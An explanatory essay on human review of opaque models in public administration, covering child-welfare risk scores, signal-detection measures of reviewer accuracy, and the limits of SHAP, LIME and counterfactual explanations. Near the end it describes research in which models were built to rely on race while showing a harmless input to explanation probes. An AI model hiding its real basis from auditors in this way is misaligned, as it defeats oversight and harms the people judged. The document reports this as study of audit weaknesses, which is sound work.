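# Can officers review the outputs of black-box models in administrative decisions?

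## The officer, the model and the decision under review

Public agencies use computer models to help decide, for example, which families a social worker should visit, which benefit claims need further checking, and how much help a jobseeker gets. The models make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is an official who reviews the model's answer before the agency acts on it. The official often cannot see how the model reached that answer.

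The child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls to report a concern, a call screener takes the details, looks the family up in public records and runs the tool, which returns a number from 1 to 20. A higher number means a higher estimated probability that the child will enter foster care within two years. The screener recommends for or against an investigation, and a supervisor decides after seeing the case report, the recommendation and the number. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports observations of two supervisors at the county's office. They made 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or one every six to seven minutes. One of them described a difficult kind of case, in which the score was 19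 but nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it.

When the model's score is 18 or above, the county's rules call for an investigation, and a supervisor who wants to close the case must go through an override process. The supervisor cannot tell from the score alone whether it is high because the records hold something the caller did not know or because the model counted a relative who left years ago.

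### Which decisions, and where the model comes in

Officers here are officials who decide or review individual cases. They include call screeners and their supervisors, benefit caseworkers, visa and asylum decision-makers, employment advisers, tax inspectors and the staff of company registers. Their agencies use models at different stages of the work.

Some models select cases for investigation. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which used an algorithm to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. The Dutch tax authorities reportedly used one to look for tax fraud, and a model that flags newly registered companies as possible shells would do the same sort of work. Other models recommend an outcome, or come close to it. The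 UK Home Office used a tool that gave each visa application a risk rating, until it agreed in 2020 to stop. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Language models have added another role, which is to prepare the text an officer works from, such as a summary of a long interview or a draft letter.

Where the model sits in the process limits which errors an officer can correct. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, observes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. In Allegheny, supervisors see low scores as well as high ones, so they can disagree with either. A benefit investigator who sees only flagged claims can clear people the model wrongly flagged but cannot catch fraud it missed.

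### Why the officer cannot see inside

The most familiar reason a model is a black box is its complexity. A single decision tree is a series of if-then questions that a patient reader can follow. Gradient boosting, a common improvement, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. This tends to increase accuracy but makes the model far harder to explain. Neural networks, built from layers of simple calculations with up to billions of adjustable numbers, are harder still to explain. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* that such a system can be fully open to inspection and still inscrutable, because there is too much of it to analyse.

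Secrecy can also make a model a black box, even when the model is quite simple. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar screening tool in a large Colorado county. The full list of several hundred candidate inputs is public, but the designers and the county agreed not to disclose which of them the finished model uses.

Agencies may also fail to explain the model to their staff. Allegheny County publishes documentation of its tool on the web, but according to Kawakami and colleagues, the people running it deliberately told the hotline's officers very little. They reasonably feared that officers who knew how the score worked would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. As a result, one call screener who used the tool daily asked the visiting researcher how it worked.

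Neither of these child-protection tools is complicated by modern standards. Both are logistic regressions. Such a model gives each input x a fixed weight w, adds up the weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

The Colorado designers fitted their model with LASSO, a method that pushes the weights of less useful inputs to zero. Anyone who has the weights and the inputs can work out which facts raised a score and by how much. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the Allegheny tool as a "glass-box" system and keeps "black-box" for models that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect.

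That classification suits an auditor but is of little use to a supervisor who sees a score of 19 and not the model's weights. The Colorado officers were somewhat better off because they knew what went into the model and what it predicted, but they weren't told why a particular score was high or low either. For the purpose of judging review, a black-box model is therefore any model whose route from input to output the officer cannot follow, whether because it is too complex, because someone keeps it secret or because nobody has explained it to them. The remedy depends on the cause. An agency can decide to disclose a secret model or explain it to officers, but if the model is too complex, the agency needs a different model or an explanation method, and the record of those methods is a good deal more mixed.

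### What the officer has to check

How much an officer can do also depends on the kind of output, and it depends less on the model's inner workings than one might expect.

If a model reports that a company's registration form lacks a signature, the officer can open the form and look. This output is checkable because the officer can verify it against the file at the time. The model may be a neural network that nobody can follow, but that hardly matters for this check. Sarid and Ben-Zvi make the same point about facial recognition, where a person can compare the photographs whatever the software did. They reserve the word "inscrutable" for algorithms whose predictions nobody can verify independently on receiving them. Checkable outputs still take time to verify, some more than others. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions,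 notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an operator can quickly confirm that a picture shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence.

A predictive output is about a future or hidden fact, such as the risk of harm or fraud, which the file alone cannot confirm. The Allegheny score is an example. In the Colorado version, a score of 1 corresponds to a chance of less than 0.5 percent that the child will enter foster care within two years, a score of 15 to 14 percent, and a score of 20 to 48 percent. If the model is exactly right about the children who score 20, slightly more than half of them will stay out of foster care for those two years, so the fact that one of them stays at home does not show that the score was wrong. The officer also has to decide before the outcome is known. One can say little more about a single score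 than whether it fits the facts of the case, properly weighed. Checking whether the model's percentages are right requires the outcomes of many cases.

The predicted event may also differ from what the officer has to decide. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how AI projects go wrong before anyone builds them, notes that the Allegheny model uses foster-care placement as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while the hotline's workers focus on whether the child is safe now. A score could predict placement perfectly and still be a poor guide to the child's immediate safety. Fraud is a little easier in this respect because it has already happened or it hasn't, and an investigator who looks beyond the file may find out which, though only in the cases that someone follows up.

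An officer can still check a predictive output in part, because they can sometimes check what went into it. Workers in Allegheny recalled a case in which the score seemed high mainly because the data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The call screener knew this. But an officer can know that an input is misleading without knowing what the score should be. Some staff partly got around this problem by running the tool with and without a given relative and comparing the two scores.

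Generated text is a summary, a search answer or a draft that a language model has written, such as a two-page summary of a long asylum interview. If the officer has the transcript and the time, they can check any sentence in the summary by finding the passage it came from. Omissions are harder to find, because the officer has to read the whole interview, which the summary was meant to spare them, to discover that it left out a remark about a threat.

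Generated text can also read smoothly when it is wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues cite MyCity, New York City's chatbot for helping business owners with local rules, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A reader who needed the chatbot might miss an error that an employment lawyer would spot at once. Asking the system to justify its answer may not help, since its explanation need not reflect what produced the answer.

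### What "review" can mean

Legislators rely on human review because a person can notice circumstances the model has no data on, and can stop a biased or mistaken output before it does harm. Review also keeps an identifiable official answerable for the decision.

Both hopes depend on the officer being able to detect a wrong output. This is the plainest meaning of review, and the safeguard against error relies on it. The officer needs something to compare the output with, such as the form, the transcript or a fact about the family that was missing from the model's input.

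Giving the affected person reasons is a separate task. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that reasons allow outsiders to scrutinise a decision and treat the person as someone capable of reasoning rather than as an object of power. "Your family scored 19" is not much of a reason in this sense, because it gives a parent nothing to dispute. Some legal scholars reply that human decisions are just as opaque, since nobody can observe an official's reasoning. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the comparison, and they seem right, at least about review, because a parent can ask an officer which facts counted and challenge the answer.

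An officer can do one of these jobs well and fail at the other. One officer might write clear and honest reasons, all drawn from the file, for an investigation that began only because of a faulty score. Another might notice that a visa rating is based on the wrong date of birth but not know how to explain the rating to the applicant.

Review can also mean that the officer has the time and authority to decide differently from the model. Polish employment advisers formally had the authority, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the model's category, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade doing so. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning about officials who "rubber stamp" a machine's decision because they lack "time, context or skills". Of these,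 only skill belongs to the officer alone, while the agency largely controls time and context.

Allegheny is a less clear-cut case. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states that its call screeners always keep the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider view of risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the same hotline, reports that the county wrote guidelines strongly encouraging investigation of the highest-scoring cases. Both statements can be true, because a supervisor may close a case with a score of 19 but must follow an extra procedure to do so. Opening an investigation requires no such procedure, and this difference is bound to have some influence on a busy supervisor.

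The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the power to override, and intentions that suit the role. These conditions cover detection and authority fairly well, but they don't include giving reasons to the affected person, which the EDPS treats as a separate obligation of the agency. An agency could therefore meet all four and still leave a claimant not knowing why the decision went against them.

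### Following the model, and departing from it

An override is an officer's decision that departs from the model's output. Allegheny uses the word for its formal procedure for scores of 18 and above, but a supervisor who orders an investigation despite a score of 3 has also overridden the model. An officer who overrides a correct output has made a mistake, which may be grave in child protection or asylum cases.

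Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any tendency to believe computers, but the narrower definition is useful because it separates two different problems. An officer who accepts a system's finding that a form is unsigned, while the signed form is open on the desk, shows automation bias. An officer who accepts a fraud score when nothing in the file contradicts it may have nothing better to rely on. Training might help the first officer, but the second needs more information, and the two cases look identical in a log of decisions.

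Selective adherence means following a machine's output mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, an officer who distrusts applicants from a particular country might treat a high risk rating as decisive for them, but read the file carefully when anyone else receives the same rating, and often override it. This officer does not defer to the machine in general, so a count of overrides would suggest independent judgment. Detecting the bias would require comparing whose ratings the officer overrides.

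## What a reviewer needs in order to catch a wrong output: the theory

To judge how well an officer reviews a model's outputs, an agency has to know both how often the officer rejects wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. The first rate is not enough on its own, because an officer who rejects every output catches every mistake but also throws out everything the model got right.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It deals with yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the theory to study how well people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

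### Sensitivity and response bias

An officer who reads a file and the model's output forms some degree of suspicion that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. The officer rejects an output when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the officer's suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the officer rejects outputs, which depends on where they set the threshold.

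The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs the officer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs they reject. If suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs, and another of the same width but further along for wrong ones, these two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. An officer with a d′ of 0 rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate, which is no better than chance. A lower c means the officer rejects on weaker evidence.

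Take an imaginary officer, Ruth, who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Her d′ is about 1.1. After a scandal, her manager tells her to be more careful, and she starts to reject anything that looks slightly odd. Her hit rate rises to 80%, which would look like an improvement if reported alone, but her false-alarm rate also rises, to 40%, and her d′ is still about 1.1. She has lowered her threshold for rejection, but she is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones because she has no new information.

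Experiments confirm that sensitivity and threshold can change separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked unaided, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the change. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but similar thresholds to everyone else.

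Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a more extreme case with language models as the reviewers. In their paper, *Beyond accuracy* (which shares its main title with the paper on public services cited earlier), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. The models caught practically every planted error however long the account was, but with longer accounts the most affected model rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58%. The increase in false alarms is more interesting than the high hit rate, which is not very surprising because the reviewers were not officers and the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on display.

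An agency that tests its officers can easily reward suspicion if it counts only the errors they catch. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how people work with AI, make this point about testing in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring false alarms as well.

### When overrides reduce errors

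Now suppose that the model gives a yes-or-no output in each of N cases, and that a share p of the outputs is wrong. If the officer rejects a wrong output, the decision becomes right. If they reject a right output, it becomes wrong. Without review there are pN errors. With review, the errors that remain are the wrong outputs the officer missed plus the right ones they spoiled:

N × [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F]

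This is smaller than pN only if

pH > (1 − p)F

In words, the officer must correct more outputs than they spoil. Right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so an officer with even a modest false-alarm rate can spoil many of them. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, 100 of which have wrong outputs. It also includes a second imaginary officer, Omar, who catches as many errors as Ruth but rejects only 5% of right outputs.

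| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Ruth (H = 60%, F = 20%) | 60 | 180 | 220 |
| Ruth after the scandal (H = 80%, F = 40%) | 80 | 360 | 380 |
| Omar (H = 60%, F = 5%) | 60 | 45 | 85 |

Ruth catches most of the model's mistakes but still more than doubles the total number of errors. Omar, who catches 60% of the mistakes, reduces the total, but by less than 60%.

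An officer meets the condition exactly when more than half of their overrides are correct. Ruth overrides 240 outputs and is correct in 60 of them, while Omar overrides 105 and is also correct in 60. An agency that can establish the truth afterwards could therefore check a sample of an officer's overrides to learn whether they reduce errors, without checking the cases in which the officer agreed with the model.

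Ruth could hardly fix the problem by overriding less. With a d′ of 1.1, the best she could do is reject only the dozen or so most suspicious outputs in every 1,000, which would reduce the errors from 100 to about 98. Nearly all of Omar's advantage comes from his higher d′ of 1.9.

These sums apply only when there are two possible decisions. Polish employment advisers who rejected a wrong category had two others to choose from, and could pick the wrong one. If only a share r of caught errors leads to the right decision, the condition becomes pHr > (1 − p)F, which is harder to meet. But if rejecting an output sends the case to a colleague for careful review, a false alarm takes up the colleague's time and need not produce an error.

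### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors treats them all alike, and agencies often have good reason not to. Let C₁ be the harm done when a wrong output stands and C₂ the harm done when an officer overturns a right one. Overrides then do more good than harm if

pH × C₁ > (1 − p)F × C₂

Ruth corrects 60 wrong outputs and overturns 180 right ones, so her review is worthwhile if leaving a wrong output in place does more than three times as much harm as overturning a right one.

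In child protection, the answer depends on whether the officer is overriding a low score or a high one. Mistakenly overriding a low score sends a social worker on a needless visit, which may distress the family, while mistakenly overriding a high score may leave a child in danger. A county that thinks the danger far worse should want its officers to override low scores readily and high scores only on strong evidence. Allegheny's extra procedure for closing high-scoring cases makes high scores harder to override, so it need not be mere deference to the model. But it doesn't help a supervisor recognise which high scores are wrong.

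The same reasoning gives the best threshold. An officer should reject an output when the evidence in front of them is at least β times as likely to turn up with a wrong output as with a right one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C₂ / C₁]

If 10% of outputs are wrong and missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, β is 9, so evidence that is only twice as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones is not enough to treat an output as wrong. If a missed error is three times as harmful as a false alarm, β falls to 3. Peh and colleagues give a version of the formula for β that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

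*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the same factors, and allows the person and the machine to have different thresholds. A supervisor who overrides the model may therefore accept that a child has a 20% chance of entering foster care, but think that 20% is too low to justify an investigation. That supervisor disagrees with the agency's policy but hasn't found an error in the model.

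### Why a better model is harder to review

The override condition is equivalent to H/F > (1 − p)/p. If 10% of outputs are wrong, an officer must reject wrong outputs at more than 9 times the rate at which they reject right ones. If 5% are wrong, the ratio must exceed 19, and if 1% are wrong, it must exceed 99. Omar's ratio is 12. If a new model made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, he would correct 30 of them but change about 48 right outputs to wrong ones, leaving about 68 errors. The agency would still make fewer errors than it did with the old model and Omar's review, but it would make only 50 if it used the new model without his review.

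This assumes that Omar stays as good as he was, which is optimistic because the errors that a better model still makes may well be the hard ones. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a magazine article on the psychology of oversight, discusses how often doctors who are right in 80% of cases could spot the wrong diagnoses of a hypothetical system that is right in 90%. If a doctor replaces the system's answer with their own whenever they disagree, the final answers are right in 80% of cases. Overriding the system in this way reduces errors only if the doctor is more accurate than the system.

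Reviewers can also become less attentive when a system works reliably. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that it is then rational for people to turn to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can make them careless.

An agency can limit the errors that reviewers introduce by having them review only the cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it can pick out 200 such cases from its 1,000, and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Ruth, who greatly increased the number of errors when she reviewed every case, would now correct 36 outputs and spoil 28, so total errors would fall from 100 to 92. This small gain depends on Ruth doing as well on these cases as on the others, although they may be difficult for her too. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version in which the model produces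 a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set.

### Where sensitivity can come from

The most dependable way for an officer to catch a wrong output is to check it directly. When an output can be checked this way, such as a report of a missing signature, the officer's hit rate can approach 100% and their false-alarm rate can approach zero.

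Facts that the model lacks can also raise sensitivity. The Allegheny screener who knew that a child's father was in jail had a specific reason to doubt a high score. When a fault in the tool produced wrong scores, officers there could fall back on their own knowledge of a case. But the officer has to know that the model lacks the fact. If a screener finds an old arrest in the file and mentally adds it to a score that already includes it, the arrest is counted twice. A list of the model's inputs would prevent this mistake, even if the officer didn't know how the model combines them.

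An officer may also know where the model tends to go wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers recognise a snowy scene and override the setting without tracing the camera's calculation. Similarly, an officer might know that a system's yes answers are rarely wrong, and scrutinise only its no answers. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry about inscrutable models, but they accept that a tool for selecting tax audits can be comprehensible if people can explain its likely effects and biases, even though its workings remain obscure. An officer who handles one case at a time is unlikely to discover these weak spots alone, so somebody has to find them by comparing many outputs with the truth, and then tell the officers.

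Finally, an explanation can help if it looks different when the output is wrong. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung, which should make any doctor doubt the diagnosis. They also give two reasons such clear signals are rare. A model can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, and then the explanation reassures the officer. It can also give a bad explanation for a right answer, and then the officer may reject a correct output.

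Suppose that an odd-looking explanation accompanies 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. It is a clue to error, since it is three times as common when the output is wrong. But in the example of 1,000 cases, an officer who rejected every output with an odd explanation would correct 30 wrong outputs and overturn 90 right ones, so the clue is useful only together with other evidence.

### Judging the case and judging the model

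Benk and Miller distinguish two questions that a person with an AI adviser has to answer: "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" An officer can answer the first by reading the file and forming a view, which takes expertise and time but no insight into the model. Judging whether the model reasoned well about the case does require some insight, because the officer needs to know what the model relied on.

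Many people who call for human review mean that the officer should judge the case afresh. This saves no labour, and if the officer's view always prevails, the errors that remain are the officer's own, as with the doctors who were right 80% of the time. The agency gains from combining officer and model only when officers reserve overrides for cases where they have better evidence than the model had.

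Seeing a model's output also makes it hard to judge the case afresh. Sterz and colleagues warn that a high risk score makes people notice the facts that fit it, and suggest that officers might see the output only after making up their own minds. The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring doctors to make an independent assessment did not make their oversight more effective.

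### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide a single case only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Much work on explaining AI aims instead to show how a model reasoned, which they consider the wrong aim for this purpose.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a system shows only that there is a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, even a poor system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that names the right category for a picture only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people always tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, by accepting its correct answers and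 doing the other cases themselves.

So an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. If a summary of an asylum interview cites a passage for each sentence, an officer can check the sentences against the passages, whether or not those passages caused the model to write them. But a complete and accurate list of a large model's weights would be useless to the officer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an output by weighing the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of just agreeing. An explanation that takes as long to assess as the task itself therefore makes no difference. In their experiments, which also used mazes, explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers when the maze was hard, but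 not when it was easy. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. An explanation that takes five minutes to check would be little help to a supervisor who has six minutes per case.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 earlier results on people deciding with AI explanations. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three they did better with only a recommendation and a confidence score, without any explanation. The pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were sorting results already published. Doing better than both the person and the AI is also a demanding test, and an explanation could fail it but still help an officer catch some errors.

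A reviewer may also be able to verify one answer but not its opposite. If the system's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may be another way through. Similarly, a single quotation can confirm that an applicant mentioned a threat, but not that they never did.

Officers reviewing a prediction often have nothing like a path to trace. A family's risk score can be too high even if every fact that raised it is true, and a list of those facts gives the officer no quick way to tell. Chance also limits what a reviewer can catch. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files and identical predictions, one of whom repays while the other defaults. Judged by results, following the model was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart.

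They therefore prefer to ask whether the person followed the model when it could be expected to outperform that person. This seems a fairer test of an officer's decision in a single case. Hit and false-alarm rates are still useful for predictive outputs, but only over many cases, and the best attainable rates may be well short of perfect.

### What effective oversight requires, and whether it requires interpretability

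Sensitivity is no use to an officer who cannot act on it, and the EDPS warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS's own list closely resembles:

- Causal power: the officer can really change the system or its effects. An override button that does nothing doesn't count, and nor does the right to object in an office that ignores objections.
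- Epistemic access: the officer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the officer can choose an action and carry it through, which someone who is exhausted or bored stiff may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the officer wants to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour fails this condition, however well informed they are.

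*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, which requires that the relevant information be available and that the officer notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, officers need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time they have.

Epistemic access might depend on whether anyone can interpret the model, but causal power, self-control and fitting intentions don't. Sterz and colleagues list eleven things that can improve epistemic access. An understandable system is only one of them, and others include training, domain expertise and the selection of outputs to review. Gaube and colleagues say that transparency, including explanations, may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but also that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

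Whether an officer can meet all four conditions depends on the output. If the output is checkable, an officer who has the file and enough time can meet them even if nobody understands the model. The same is true of the sentences in a generated summary.

Predictive outputs are harder to review. Officers can have adequate epistemic access when they know a relevant fact that the model lacks, or when someone has told them about one of the model's weak spots. Otherwise, the model has already used whatever the officer can find in the file, and a wrong score looks much like a right one. H is then about equal to F, so the override condition reduces to p > 1 − p, and the officer's overrides would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than half the time.

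An interpretable model could help somewhat. If the screen showed which facts had raised a score, a screener would notice a misleading one at once, without running the tool twice. Showing these facts would take little work with a simple regression. But it would not help the screener judge whether the model gives too much weight to a true and relevant fact, because that depends on how similar cases turned out.

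Unfairness is even harder to detect for someone who reviews single cases. Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer first needs a standard of fairness to judge outputs against. If the standard compares groups, such as whether families with similar circumstances receive similar scores, a single file contains almost none of the evidence. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the correction of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people such as the system's developers look at many decisions over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the model.

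## What explanation methods show an officer and what they leave out

Suppose a fraud model gives a benefit claim a score of 0.55, meaning an estimated 55% chance of fraud. Two facts in the file are unusual. The claimant changed address last month, and the income on the form doesn't match the employer's records. With neither fact, the claim would score 0.10. With only the change of address it would score 0.25, and with only the income mismatch 0.30.

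An officer who sees only the 0.55 has little basis for judging it. Several methods would give the officer different kinds of information about the model, but none directly shows whether the score is wrong.

### Dividing the score among the facts

Feature attribution divides the difference between a score and a baseline among the input facts. Here the score is 0.55 and the baseline is 0.10, so the method divides 0.45. But the effect of one fact depends on whether the other is already present. The change of address adds 0.15 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.25) but 0.25 if it comes after the income mismatch (from 0.30 to 0.55).

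Shapley values, which come from a branch of economics concerned with sharing the gains of a joint effort, solve this by averaging over every order in which the facts could arrive:

change of address: ½ × (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.20

income mismatch: ½ × (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25

The two shares add up to 0.45, as they should. Two facts have only two possible orders, but ten facts have more than 3.6 million, so SHAP, the usual software for this, relies on shortcuts and sampling. Most models can't run with an input missing, so to leave out a fact, SHAP typically replaces it with values from other cases and averages the results. The choice of comparison cases therefore affects each fact's share. For example, a recent change of address is unusual among all claimants, but much less so among students in September.

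LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the claim and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies that are more like the original. The weights in this sum show roughly how the score responds to changes around this one claim. If each altered fact cuts a copy's influence to a quarter, LIME gives a weight of 0.23 to the change of address and 0.28 to the mismatch.

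An officer with limited time can use these numbers as a reason to check the employer's records first and the address second. The numbers don't show whether either record is wrong, or whether the mismatch is innocent. The employer may have mistyped a figure, the claimant may have entered weekly pay in a box for monthly pay, or the claimant may be hiding a second job. The model received the same mismatch in all three cases, so the mismatch has a share of 0.25 in each, and the officer can tell them apart only by making their own inquiries.

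Attributions also cover only the facts that went into the model. If the claimant phoned last week to explain the mismatch and nobody entered the call as data, the call will not appear in the explanation.

### Why subtracting a share gives the wrong answer

Suppose the agency investigates claims scoring 0.32 or more, and the officer finds that the change of address was a clerical error. The corrected claim has only the income mismatch, so the model scores it 0.30, below the threshold. If the officer instead subtracted the Shapley value of 0.20 from the original score of 0.55, the result would be 0.35, and the officer would wrongly conclude that the claim still needs investigating.

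The table shows four ways of measuring what each fact contributed to this one score.

| Measure | Change of address | Income mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the baseline on its own | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| LIME, with the weighting above | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Fall in the score if the fact is removed | 0.25 | 0.30 |

All four rows are correct, and the officer with the clerical error needed the last one.

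The problem can be much worse than an error of 0.05. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the score minus the baseline and which treat each input separately when the model does. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, nobody can rely on these shares to do better than random guessing about how the model responds to a change in one input.

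A model whose only input is income shows why. If a claimant scores 0.30 and the average is 0.10, income gets the whole 0.20 difference, because the shares must add up to it. This is true whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the attribution compares the claimant with the average claimant, not with someone who earns slightly more. Similarly, if a claimant's score equals the average, income gets a share of zero, even if a small change in income would move the score sharply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results, an inference the theorem rules out.

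The theorem describes the worst case and applies to flexible models whose inputs can take many values. Attributions are generally correct for a plain weighted sum, like the one inside the Allegheny tool. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly with the relevant input changed. Allegheny staff had done a version of this on their own when they ran the tool with and without a relative.

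### Explanations that flip, and explanations someone has rigged

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a later paper, describes a problem that arises when an agency retrains its model. If two inputs closely track each other, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones, which reverses the inputs' order of importance. A ranking that follows each model will flip when the agency retrains, and a ranking that stays fixed will misdescribe one of the models. The only other option is to rank the two inputs as tied. The paper gives a short proof of this result, which has been checked by computer.

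In one example of a credit model, SHAP can rank income as the main driver in about half of 20 retrained versions and the debt ratio in the other half, although only the random starting point of the training has changed. Of 77 public datasets surveyed, 68% showed some instability of this kind. Averaging over at least 25 models reduces these ranking reversals to below 1%, but some factors are then reported as tied.

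These results concern an input's importance across all cases, so they don't show how often the explanation of a single claim would change. They matter more to whoever writes the guidance for officers. Training that tells staff "this model is mostly about income" may be out of date after the next update, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Caraker and colleagues also cite Huang and Marques-Silva's 2024 result that SHAP can rank inputs' importance incorrectly even when every input is a yes or no.

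Methods can disagree about the order too, although they happen to agree in the table. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists who ran into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to settle them. An officer who gets only one method's answer won't know about the conflict.

Someone can also rig an explanation. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial copies of a case, which often don't resemble any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building models that based decisions about real people on race but switched to a harmless input when a case looked artificial. The explanations then pointed to the harmless input. An agency buying a model from a vendor might reasonably worry about this, but an officer can't detect it by reading one explanation,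 because detecting it requires comparing the model's outputs on real cases.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts of a case that would have led to a different output. For the example claim, it might read: "Without the change of address, the score would have been 0.30 and the claim would not have been flagged." A program finds this change by searching for the most similar version of the case that would get a different output, and it can confirm the result by running the model on that version.

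A counterfactual explanation is more useful than a Shapley value to an officer who has found a clerical error, because it shows what the model would output with the error corrected. It is also guaranteed to be true of the model, provided the program actually ran the altered case.

The weakness of this method is that it shows only one or a few of the changes that would have cleared the claim, when with dozens of inputs there may be hundreds. Removing the income mismatch, for example, would also have cleared it, by lowering the score to 0.25. Which changes the program shows depends on how its designer measured closeness. There is no objective answer to whether a different address is a smaller change than £50 more a month, so an officer may see the address and never learn about the income.

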